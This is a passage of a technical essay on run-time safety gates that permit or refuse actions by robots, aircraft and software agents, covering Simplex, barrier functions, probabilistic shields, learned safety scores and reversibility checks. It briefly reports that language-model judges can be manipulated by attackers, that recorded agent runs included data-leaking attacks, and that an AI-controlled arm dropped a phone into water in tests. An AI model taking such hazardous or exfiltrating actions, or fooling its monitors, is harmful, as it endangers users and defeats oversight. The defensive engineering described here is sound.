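# Gating autonomous actions on numeric safety metrics at run time: design choices, latency budgets and failure modes

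## What a run-time safety gate is and what it has to get right

A run-time safety gate is a component that permits or refuses each action an autonomous system proposes. The gate reads one or more numbers, called metrics, such as the free distance in front of a robot, the predicted height of an aircraft above the terrain, or a risk score for a command that a software agent is about to run. It compares each metric with a threshold and allows the action only if every metric passes. "Run-time" means that the gate does this while the system is operating, unlike the testing and mathematical proof that engineers do before release.

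Engineers use safety gates when they cannot verify whatever chooses the actions, which is often a neural network or a program too complex to prove correct, but can also be a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump still has to be safe. Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance, while other fields call the gate an enforcer, shield, safety monitor or guardrail.

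### One control cycle

A control system repeats the same round of sensing, deciding and acting. One round is a control cycle, and its length is the control period. A gate adds its own steps to the round:

1. The controller proposes an action: a velocity for a robot, a turn for an aircraft, a database write for a software agent.
2. The gate gathers the measurements it needs and discards any that cannot be right, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees.
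3. From the measurements and the proposed action it computes its metrics. Many gates predict where the action would take the system by the end of the period and evaluate the metrics there.
4. It compares each metric with its threshold.
5. It issues one decision, and one command reaches the motors, the valves or the database.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of research on authorizing robot actions, lists five possible outcomes of the decision: authorize the action, modify it, block it, replace it with a fallback such as a safe stop, or escalate it to a human. Its author is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this business, and so has a commercial interest in the review's finding that existing methods leave a gap. Blocking and falling back differ in effect when the system has momentum, because a car keeps rolling after a steering command is blocked,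 unlike a database, which stays as it was after a blocked write.

In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno put a gate between a small drone's controller and its motors to keep the drone inside a virtual fence. The gate runs once per period. It passes any command that keeps the drone inside the fence and replaces any other with a safe one, such as hovering. It must act before the drone reaches the fence, because the drone drifts on after a correction and keeps moving between checks. It therefore intervenes when the remaining distance falls to δB + δP, where δB is the farthest the drone can drift against the correction and δP is the farthest it can fly in one period. The distance between this threshold and the point where harm becomes possible is the margin. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior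 of Aircraft Systems* (2021) similarly separates the "predefined bounds" that the system must never cross from a trigger threshold, derived from those bounds, at which recovery begins.

A gate can err in two directions. A false permit lets an unsafe action through, and a false refusal stops a safe one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call these missed detections and false alarms, and match them with the Type II and Type I errors of statistics. For software agents, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) has exact versions. A gate is sound if, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes, the sequence that actually takes effect never breaks the safety policy. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters any action in a sequence that complies with the policy. Falling short of transparency has a measure, the utility loss:

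U(g) = P(the gate alters the action | the proposed action complies)

It is easy to make a gate either sound or transparent, but hard to make it both. A gate that blocks everything is sound, provided that blocking does no harm, and a gate that permits everything is transparent. False refusals can reduce safety as well as prevent useful work. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of an automatic recovery system for the F-16 fighter, one pilot expected a single unnecessary pull-up to make pilots switch the system off, which would have left them with no protection.

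Or's notion of a "silent failure" includes both false permits and actions that turned out harmless but that the gate authorized without enough evidence. Counting the harmless cases is sensible because a gate that relies on luck will eventually permit a harmful action.

### Alarms, permission lists and filters

An alarm measures and compares as a gate does, but it doesn't stop anything. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him to pull up and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The system overrides the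 pilot's commands only when the predicted recovery path would come too close to the terrain.

A permission list can stop actions, but it takes no measurements. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes such a system for software agents. A function takes the call the agent wants to make, a "passport" recording the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and a set of written rules, and it returns allow, deny or escalate. The same inputs always give the same answer, which makes the function easy to test and audit. But a list can only record that a forklift may enter aisle 4, and detecting whether somebody is standing there requires a sensor. A gate can combine both kinds of check in one decision, so that an action must pass the site rules and permissions as well as the checks on the state of the world and physical feasibility.

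A safety filter changes a proposed command to the nearest one that meets the safety constraints, usually by minimizing the squared difference between the two. It can brake a car gently where a switch would brake it at full force. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an abrupt switch can flip rapidly back and forth and wear out the actuators, while a filter's corrections are smooth but generally need more computation. Or points out that the action, the state and the constraints must all be in a form the filter can evaluate. Velocities meet this requirement easily, but "delete the customer table" has no obvious nearest safe version. Gates and filters overlap, since a gate that modifies an action is filtering it.

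### The Simplex architecture

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the standard form of this idea, called Simplex, in the 1990s. A Simplex system has an unverified complex controller that performs well, a verified simple controller, and a verified decision module that switches between them. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, state that the module must switch to the simple controller when the machine could leave its safe region within the next update period. The decision module is a gate that always falls back to the simple controller when it blocks the complex one.

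Simplex was originally designed for software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down. Simplex lets engineers try new software on a running system with a safe fallback. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put any bugs they liked into the control program. The paper reports that the audience could improve the control but never degrade it.

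Sha explains the principle with sorting. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program against a timer, allow it only to rearrange items, not to add, drop or change them, and then check that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. This works because checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

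With a physical machine there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check something else, namely whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after carrying the command out. The decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the others pass, good or bad. Hobbs and colleagues write the procedure as a short algorithm:

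1. Take the current state and the complex controller's command, and compute the next state.
2. If that state lies in the set of states that the simple controller can keep safe indefinitely, send the command.
3. If it does not, send the simple controller's command.

A system that starts inside the set never leaves it, because the gate blocks commands that would take it out and the simple controller, by the definition of the set, keeps it in. The proof makes no assumptions about the complex controller, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. However, the proof relies on the model that predicts the next state, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine deviates far enough from that model.

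Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has new, elaborate software for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. By 2008, those laws had been in service for more than 25 years. Under its normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

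Researchers now apply this design to machine learning. In *GURU* (2026), the complex tier is a hierarchy of learned agents, the verified tier is a set of validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms, and a rules engine switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the one it replaces. This makes the scheme practical, because a routine that stops a vehicle can stand in for an entire driving program.

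### A robot in a warehouse aisle

Or works through a case small enough to check by hand. A learned planner receives the instruction "move to the target pallet" and proposes a speed for the robot. The gate must establish that the robot could still stop in time at that speed. The distance it needs is

d = v·τ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay between perceiving and acting, a the braking deceleration and m an added safety margin. At 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 s, the robot travels 0.30 m before the brakes take hold. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 m. With a margin of 0.20 m the total is 0.95 m. If something blocks the robot's view, so that it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor, the gate refuses.

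The formula does not include the planner's confidence. A learned model can assign high confidence to a plan that fits the instruction perfectly, even when the robot has too little room to stop. The required clearance grows faster than speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 2.4 m/s, the robot would need 2.6 m. Solving the formula for speed shows that a clearance of 0.8 m supports about 1.04 m/s, so a gate that can modify actions could let the robot proceed at 1 m/s instead of holding it back.

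### The safety argument in five premises

The case for putting a gate in front of an unverified controller rests on five premises:

1. The metric tracks the hazard, so that an action whose metric passes really is safe.
2. The measured value is close enough to the true one for the margin to cover the difference.
3. The decision takes effect while the measurement still holds.
4. Every outward action passes through the gate.
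5. A refusal leaves the system safe.

Together, the five premises imply that the system stays safe whatever the controller proposes. Every proposed action must go through the gate, which either permits or refuses it. If the gate permits the action, the measured value met the threshold, the true value was close enough to the measured one and has not changed too much since, and so the action is safe. If the gate refuses it, the system is safe by the last premise. The argument's appeal is that it assumes nothing about the controller, but it depends entirely on the five premises, and a diagram showing the right components does not establish them. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) makes this point about Simplex, whose safety case must still examine the sensors, power supplies and processors that its parts share, verify that the decision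 module detects hazards early enough, and show that the fallback can keep the system in its safe set.

For each premise, a counterexample shows that it is necessary. For the link between metric and hazard, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. A gate that checks only the distance to the wall, with a threshold of one foot, would let the car continue, and it would crash even if the sensor were perfect and the decision instant. The gate needs a metric that distinguishes recoverable states, from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, from states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but the fallback can no longer prevent harm.

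Accuracy fails in the warehouse when a pallet is missing from the robot's map. Suppose the map shows two metres of clear floor, but the pallet stands 0.7 m ahead. The gate computes the stopping distance correctly, compares it with the two metres on the map and permits the move. The robot needs 0.75 m to stop, so it would hit the pallet even if it noticed it at that moment. As Or observes, the other layers may not catch the mistake either. The instruction is harmless, so a check on its content passes, and the motor controller may accept the command because it relies on the same wrong map.

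A delay can cause a collision even when the same robot's distance reading of 1.0 m is accurate. The gate permits 1.2 m/s because the robot should need only 0.95 m at that speed. If an overloaded processor raises the delay to 0.5 s, twice the assumed figure, the robot travels 0.60 m before it brakes and needs another 0.45 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The gate itself can also cause the delay. In the drone experiments of de Niza and colleagues, the solver that evaluated the safety check had no guaranteed worst-case running time. When it ran late, separate code had to issue a hover command to keep the drone inside its fence.

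A gate protects only against the actions that must pass through it. Sha and colleagues built this rule into Simplex early on by letting the untrusted programs in a module communicate only with one another and with the safety unit, if the system has one. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which software agents had to complete a verification step before writing any data. When enforcement depended on the phase of work the agent appeared to be in, 4.4% of writes still came before verification, compared with 4.3% with no enforcement. With the check in the write call itself, none of 467 writes came too early, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. The experiment used a single model and a yes-or-no check, but the lesson about placement applies equally to a gate that uses a numeric metric.

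Refusing unsafe commands is not enough to protect a machine that cannot simply stop. A gate on a fixed-wing aircraft might correctly refuse every command that leads toward a ridge, but an aircraft already heading for the ridge will still hit it unless the gate substitutes a safe command. The fallback has to be a manoeuvre the aircraft can sustain, such as circling in clear air, and it has to work from wherever the refusal happens. Under the ASTM standard, if the recovery function takes over but cannot keep the aircraft within its predefined bounds, the run-time assurance system as a whole has failed.

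## Choosing the quantity to measure

The metric has to show whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. A gate that checks only the distance to a wall would let a car two feet away continue at 100 miles per hour, because the car has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues give a second example, of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. The following aircraft can be slightly more than 30 metres from its leader and still be closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent will keep it outside the limit.

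### Recoverable states

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint at that moment. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The car near the wall is in a state that is admissible but not recoverable.

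For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, a short formula separates the two:

h = c − v²/(2a)

Here c is the clearance, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. The second term is the braking distance, so h is the distance left once the vehicle has stopped. The state is recoverable when h is zero or more. The warehouse robot with 1.0 m of clear floor, a speed of 1.2 m/s and brakes of 1.6 m/s² has h = 0.55 m. If a wet floor halved its braking deceleration, the same robot in the same position would have only 0.10 m. Recoverability therefore depends on the fallback as well as the state. This h omits the reaction delay and the added margin in Or's stopping formula. With both included, the robot on the dry floor has 0.05 m to spare.

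Time to collision is a simpler metric that also takes speed into account. It is the clearance divided by the closing speed, which gives 0.83 s for the robot and about 0.014 s for the car near the wall. Any fixed threshold on it suits only one speed. A vehicle can stop in time if its clearance c is at least v²/(2a), so dividing by v gives a required time to collision of v/(2a), which grows with speed. The robot needs 0.375 s at 1.2 m/s and 0.75 s at 2.4 m/s. A threshold of 0.5 s is safe at the lower speed, but at the higher one it allows a clearance of 1.2 m when the robot needs 1.8 m to stop. Time to collision is also accurate only if speeds stay constant. A car following close behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision until the lorry brakes.

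Even with h as the metric, the gate has to allow for how much the state can change before the next check. Mehmood and colleagues describe a common rule in which engineers multiply the state's maximum rate of change by the control period and shrink the recoverable set by that amount. The gate switches to the fallback as soon as the system is outside the smaller set.

Suppose the robot's motors can accelerate it at up to 4 m/s² and the control period is 0.1 s. Within one period h could then fall at up to 5.6 m/s, so the rule reserves 0.56 m. Because h is only 0.55 m, the gate switches to the fallback. The reserve must use the fastest rate at any point in the period. At the start of the period h can fall at only 4.2 m/s, which would give a reserve of 0.42 m, but full acceleration over the whole period would reduce h by 0.49 m.

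This rule takes little computation because it assumes the worst possible action instead of evaluating the proposed one. This also makes it strict, so it stops the robot even if the planner only commands it to continue at 1.2 m/s, which would leave h at a comfortable 0.43 m. A gate that predicts the effect of the actual command can let the robot continue.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h that is positive inside a recoverable set and zero on its edge. In every state, some available command must also keep h from falling too fast. The idea comes from Nagumo's theorem, under which a system cannot leave a set if h never decreases at the set's edge. A barrier function also limits how fast h may fall inside the set. It can fall quickly far from the edge, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does.

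Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, give the condition for a controller that acts once per cycle:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(now)

By induction, h stays non-negative if it starts at zero or more and the gate enforces the condition in every cycle. Since λ is at most 1, the factor 1 − λ is never negative, so a non-negative h in one cycle implies a non-negative h in the next. After k cycles, h is at least (1 − λ)ᵏ times its starting value. This bound can approach zero but cannot go below it. Paredes Salazar and colleagues take λ strictly between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, the condition becomes h(next) ≥ 0, which is the Simplex rule that the next state must be recoverable.

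The robot starts with h = 0.55, and its planner proposes speeding up from 1.2 to 1.6 m/s over one 0.1 s period. The robot would cover 0.14 m in that time, leaving 0.86 m of clear floor. It would need 0.80 m to stop, so h(next) would be about 0.06. At λ = 0.2, the gate refuses the action because h(next) must be at least 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. At λ = 1, the gate permits it because h(next) only has to be at least zero.

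According to the model, the action is safe either way, because the robot could still stop with 6 cm to spare. λ determines how quickly the controller may use up the spare distance. At λ = 0.2, it takes at least ten cycles, or one second, to bring h from 0.55 down to 0.06, which gives later measurements time to correct an early mistake. This limit also slows the robot. Even a steady 1.2 m/s fails the condition, since 0.43 is less than 0.44, so the robot has to slow to about 1.19 m/s. λ also has to match the control period. A gate that runs ten times as often needs a λ of about 0.022 to allow the same rate of approach.

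As with Simplex, the guarantee assumes that the real machine behaves like the model. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the action the gate permitted at λ = 1 leaves the robot 0.74 m short of the distance it needs. Measurement error can also break the guarantee, so a barrier function needs an extra margin to allow for it.

A second assumption is that the machine has enough control force to satisfy the condition. The robot does, because under full braking the clearance and the braking distance shrink by the same amount and h stays constant. For most machines, this assumption is hard to satisfy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can construct suitable sets systematically when control force is unlimited. With limited force, the general method is to solve an equation that requires too much computation for systems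 with many variables. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited inputs as an open problem. If engineers ignore the limit, h can be positive in states where no real brake is strong enough, and the gate then has no safe command to permit.

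Finally, the induction covers only the instants at which the gate checks. Paredes Salazar and colleagues point out that a system can violate its constraints between checks. A fast robot arm, for example, can hit a post even though it is clear of the post at two successive checks. Designers can add margin or check the predicted path between samples. Commands that take effect late are a related problem. In simulations by Paredes Salazar and colleagues with a one-step delay, the system stayed within its position and speed limits when the filter predicted further ahead than the delay.

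### Predicting the recovery

Many machines have no formula for their recoverable set, so the gate can instead simulate the fallback from the state that the proposed action would produce. Hobbs and colleagues accept that state if the simulated recovery stays within the constraints for a fixed time and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe. For a ground vehicle, ending in this region can mean standing still in a safe place. Because the region is proved safe, a simulation of a few seconds can give a guarantee without a time limit.

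Singletary and colleagues reduce the simulation to a single number, the smaller of two values: the closest the recovery comes to any limit, and how far inside the proven region it ends. They flew the system on a US Air Force research F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, position and g-force. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the developers report that the system kept the aircraft within them in every test. The flights are good evidence that an aircraft can compute such a metric in flight. They are weaker evidence about gates that only permit or refuse, because this system blended the pilot's commands with the recovery manoeuvre.

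A single simulation follows one path, but a gust can push the aircraft onto another. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time under any disturbance the model allows. If the whole set avoids the unsafe states and ends inside the proven region, no disturbance in the model can make the recovery fail. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan computed such sets on board two small quadrotors that an unsafe controller was steering into each other. The quadrotors together had eight state variables. Each computation took less than five milliseconds, and the system could update its commands 100 times a second. The gate only has to show in each cycle that the fallback controller would work, so that controller might never have to fly the aircraft.

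Exact reachable sets usually take too long to compute, so Llanes and colleagues enclosed them in boxes. Jäger and colleagues explain why simple shapes make a gate overcautious. A box around a curved set includes states that the system cannot reach, and the next box has to enclose everything that could follow from those states. The excess grows at every step, so the fallback takes over earlier than necessary. Engineers can instead compute the recoverable region before release and have the gate look it up, which is fast, but a fixed region has to allow for the worst conditions. Predicting further ahead doesn't necessarily help either, because longer predictions can be more sensitive to noise, as Hobbs and colleagues note.

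### The probability of a violation

In some systems every useful action carries some risk, so a gate that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block almost everything useful. Probabilistic shielding replaces the distance with the estimated probability that an action will lead to a violation. The gate uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state.

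In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the gate blocks an action that raises the probability of a violation by more than a threshold compared with the safest option. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute limit. The gate permits an action if the probability that the system can stay safe for a fixed number of further steps is high enough. If no action meets this limit, the gate permits those that are nearly as safe as the safest one, so a permitted action doesn't always meet the limit. *ProbGuard* (2025) is for agents built on language models and intervenes when the estimated probability that a run will stay safe falls below a value set by the user.

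All these gates need a model of what is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges this need as the main drawback of shields but argues that it is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

Even with a perfect model, a limit on each action does not limit the total risk. Six successive actions that each carry a 2% risk of harm together carry a risk of about 11%. A gate with a limit of 2% per action permits all six, even if the operator would accept no more than 10% for the whole task. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for this reason, the usual probabilistic shields give no overall guarantee of safety.

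They also prove that no gate of this kind can be both safe and free of unnecessary refusals. In their example, an agent faces one of two situations with equal probability. In each, it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm, and the operator accepts a total risk of 50%. An agent that chooses harm only in the first situation stays within this limit, but one that chooses harm in both exceeds it. Both agents choose harm in the first situation, so the gate cannot distinguish them there. If it always permits the harmful action, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the action in the first situation, it also interferes with the agent that was within the limit.

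A gate can still guarantee a limit on total risk if it tracks the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues built gates that do this. In their experiments, these gates were safe and considerably more permissive than the alternatives, but they could require large collections of recorded histories. Their two simpler designs were less useful, because the cautious one permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A barrier function doesn't have to track past risk, because a non-negative h implies that a safe next step exists, whatever happened before.

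### Learned scores and hazards of meaning

A robot arm can pass every physical metric while lowering a phone into a bowl of water, because its path touches nothing and its speed and grip are safe. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what collision checks miss, and an arm controlled by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did this in the paper's RoboRisk tests. *HazardArena* (2026) builds 51 scenarios around such hazards by reusing the same motions with different objects. For example, inserting something into a slot is harmless, but the same movement is dangerous if the slot is an electrical socket.

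Engineers could write a constraint for phones and water and another for sockets, but they could never write one for every hazard a robot might meet in ordinary homes. This is the best argument for learned scores, because a model that has learned what phones and water are can recognize the danger of combining them without a rule for it.

The gate in *LEASH* uses a decision model, which returns a score or a choice instead of free text. The model receives the user's instruction, the current camera images, a short history, the proposed action and a written safety policy, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate permits the action only if the score is above a threshold. Software agents can use the same design, with the text of a command and its context in place of the camera images.

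The drawback of learned scores is that they lack the inductive guarantee of barrier functions. When h is non-negative, the fallback can keep it non-negative, but a safety score of 0.9 doesn't imply that the robot can stay safe in the next cycle. For example, a robot might lift a pan of hot oil with a high score and then have nowhere acceptable to put it down. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean a 10% chance of harm, unless someone has checked the scores against actual outcomes.

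*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that language-model judges can hallucinate, that attackers can manipulate them, and that they perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings. It also notes that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures. A learned score is therefore likely to be least reliable for the most serious accidents.

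These objections are good reasons not to replace a barrier function with a learned score, but they don't make the barrier function any better at protecting the phone. Kim and colleagues argue in their position paper for using both a decision gate, which screens plans for their meaning, and an action gate, which enforces physical limits on the motor commands. I think this is the right division for a robot with both kinds of hazard, since each gate covers something the other cannot measure.

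Some semantic hazards, which depend on what the objects are, can be represented geometrically. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot carrying a cup of water near a laptop. The method divides the workspace into small cubes and gives each one a risk value, with high values above the laptop, where a spill would land on it. A gate could then measure the distance to this region as it would to a wall. The learned model still has to identify the objects and their risks correctly.

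### Actions that nobody can undo

A barrier function measures whether a later correction would still work, but no correction is possible after a software agent deletes the only copy of a customer table. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much, and gives deleting unique data without a backup as an example.

Suppose a learned model gives a deletion a score of 0.95, and testing has shown that one in twenty deletions with this score is a mistake. A mistaken deletion takes time to reverse if there is a good backup, and destroys the data permanently if there isn't. The score is the same in both cases because it measures only how likely a mistake is. Before an action that could be irreversible, the gate therefore needs a separate check on whether recovery is possible, such as the age of the most recent tested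 backup.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can write the state back without needing anyone else, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The paper uses these conditions to sort software agents' actions into five classes, and by default its gate requires approval for the three least reversible. Saving a copy first can move a private file edit into a more reversible class, but only if the system confirms the copy before the edit runs.

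A backup is an imperfect fallback. In file experiments, restoring the whole saved file also erased changes that another person had made in the meantime. A backup doesn't help after a disclosure, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also observes that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

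Whether an action is reversible can depend on what the agent did earlier. Sending a message is usually harmless, but if the agent has read private files, the message may leak them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any call that can send data out as least reversible once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. In replays of recorded agent runs that included attacks, their gate would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have done so in 18. Their gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a web request as a possible leak.

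The class labels are less reliable. The researchers drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. A gate that relied on the drafts might treat too many actions as reversible.

Physical actions can be irreversible too. The *LEASH* system pauses a long robot skill just before the gripper opens or the arm pours, and scores that operation with fresh camera images. Letting go of a cup, for example, may be safe when the skill begins but unsafe by the time the arm gets there. So far the check covers only those two operations, so other irreversible steps in a long skill go unmonitored.

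### Integrity evidence

The metrics so far describe the world or the proposed action, whereas integrity evidence describes the system that produces them. A distance sensor can report its own faults, two sensors' readings can be compared, and a processor can produce cryptographic proof of which software it is running. Some of this evidence is numeric, such as the difference between two sensors' readings in centimetres, and some is yes or no.

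The gate should treat integrity evidence as a condition for trusting its other measurements, because when that evidence is bad, the clearance in the gate's formula and every other metric may be wrong. Good integrity evidence should never make up for a poor clearance, since a healthy robot with approved software can still drive into a wall.

The table compares three kinds of metric in four situations. It assumes a mobile robot with an arm, a barrier function that uses the distance sensor and the map, and a learned score that uses a working camera.

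| Situation | Barrier function | Learned score | Integrity evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is too fast to stop before a wall | Refuse | May refuse | Permit |
| The arm is about to drop a phone into water | Permit | May refuse | Permit |
| A pallet is missing from the map and out of the distance sensor's view | Permit | May refuse | Permit |
| The distance sensor keeps repeating an old reading of clear floor | Permit | May refuse | Refuse |

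The missing pallet is the most difficult case because the sensors are healthy and the software is the approved version. Only the learned score might reflect the problem, and even that isn't guaranteed.

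## Error in the measurement

A gate works from a reading of the clearance in front of a robot, which may differ from the true clearance. The second premise of the safety argument is that the reading is close enough to the true clearance for the margin to cover the difference. Whether a margin can cover the error depends on what kind of error it is.

### Which errors a margin can cover

Noise is random error that changes from one reading to the next. Bias is a constant offset, as when a distance sensor always reads 3 cm too long. Drift is an offset that grows over time as a part warms up or wears. A confidently wrong reading is far from the truth although the sensor reports nothing unusual, as when a laser passes through a glass door and measures the distance to the wall behind it.

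A margin covers noise well, because engineers can measure the scatter and reserve several times its size. It also covers a bias with a known limit. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, since the mean of 25 independent readings has a fifth of the noise of a single reading but the same offset. A margin covers drift only until the next recalibration is due, because a sensor that drifts by 2 mm a day uses up 5 cm of margin in 25 days.

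No practical margin covers a reading that is wrong but reported with high confidence. The pallet missing from the warehouse robot's map made the clearance reading 1.3 m too high. To cover this, the gate would have to require 2.25 m of clearance wherever the robot needs 0.95 m. Satellite navigation has the same problem when somebody transmits false signals. Garmin's manual *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026) warns that if such signals fully capture a receiver undetected, the guidance can be misleading for as long as they last.

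Detecting an error like this requires independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a prediction of what the sensor should read. The difference between the predicted and measured values is called a residual. A large residual is a good reason to refuse the action, but it doesn't identify the fault. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* points out that a broken sensor, an outside disturbance and a poor model can all produce the same residual.

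Learned sensors are harder to correct because their bias can depend on the situation. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines two neural networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using a wing-mounted camera. In a flight simulator, one network was good overall but had a small bias on one side of the line. The other did better on that side but made large errors far out on the opposite side. No single correction would fix either network. The aircraft taxied satisfactorily with both because the steering controller tolerated the errors, but a gate that compares the same estimate with a threshold can tolerate them only if its margin is large enough.

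### The worst-case rule

The cautious way to handle error is to consider every state that the system might really be in. Or calls these states the uncertainty set, U, and gives the rule for permitting an action a:

max over s in U, and over k, of cₖ(a, s) ≤ 0

Each cₖ is a constraint that holds when its value is zero or less. For the robot, c is the clearance it needs minus the clearance it has. The gate computes the largest value that any constraint takes anywhere in the set and permits the action only if that value is zero or less.

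At 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.95 m of clearance under Or's stopping formula. Suppose its sensor reads 1.05 m, with a standard error of 0.05 m. A gate that uses only the reading permits the move. But the requirement is only two standard errors below the reading, so if the error is Gaussian and unbiased, there is a 2.3% chance that the true clearance is too small. If U extends three standard errors on either side of the reading, it runs from 0.90 to 1.20 m. The lower end is 0.05 m short of the requirement, so a gate that tests it blocks the move.

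A gate that can modify actions does not need to refuse this one. It can slow the robot by about 0.05 m/s, because a clearance of 0.90 m supports a speed of just under 1.15 m/s. Designers also have to avoid allowing for the same error twice. The 0.95 m already includes a margin of 0.20 m, which is four standard errors of the distance sensor. The gate should subtract another 0.15 m for sensor error only if that margin was meant for something else, such as worn brakes or an uneven floor.

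Uncertainty in the speed enlarges the set. If the true speed could be 1.25 m/s, the robot needs 1.00 m of clearance instead of 0.95 m. Here the gate can find the worst case by checking only the highest speed and the shortest clearance, because the danger always rises with speed and falls with clearance. With other constraints, checking only the extremes can miss the worst case. If a robot's sideways position is uncertain, the robot might pass a post on the left at one extreme and on the right at the other, but hit it at a position in between.

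If the action satisfies every constraint throughout the set U, it can be unsafe only when the true state lies outside U. The probability of a false permit is therefore no greater than the probability that U does not contain the true state. As Or notes, U should grow when the robot's view is blocked or its state estimate is old, which makes the gate stricter when the state is less certain.

A one-sided three-sigma bound fails with a probability of 0.135%. A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so the bound would fail about 49 times an hour if the errors were independent. Most of these failures would be harmless, because the true clearance is usually well above the requirement and the next reading would correct an isolated mistake within a tenth of a second.

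Successive errors are correlated, however, because the robot views the same shiny pallet from nearly the same angle, with the same calibration and at the same temperature, and its software often smooths each reading with the previous ones. If each reading still has a 0.135% chance of failure, the average remains 49 failures an hour, but they occur in clusters. All 49 could occur in one five-second episode, during which the robot could travel six metres at 1.2 m/s. A gate that rechecks every cycle therefore handles independent errors more easily than correlated ones.

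### Barrier functions with measurement error

A barrier function needs the same protection. Its measurement-robust form requires h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(now) for every state in the uncertainty set, where h is again the clearance left after braking.

Suppose the clearance reading could be too long by up to ε. The true h is then as much as ε below the estimate, both now and in the next cycle, since the gate predicts the next value from the same reading. Substituting the worst error into the condition gives

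ĥ(next) ≥ (1 − λ)·ĥ(now) + λ·ε

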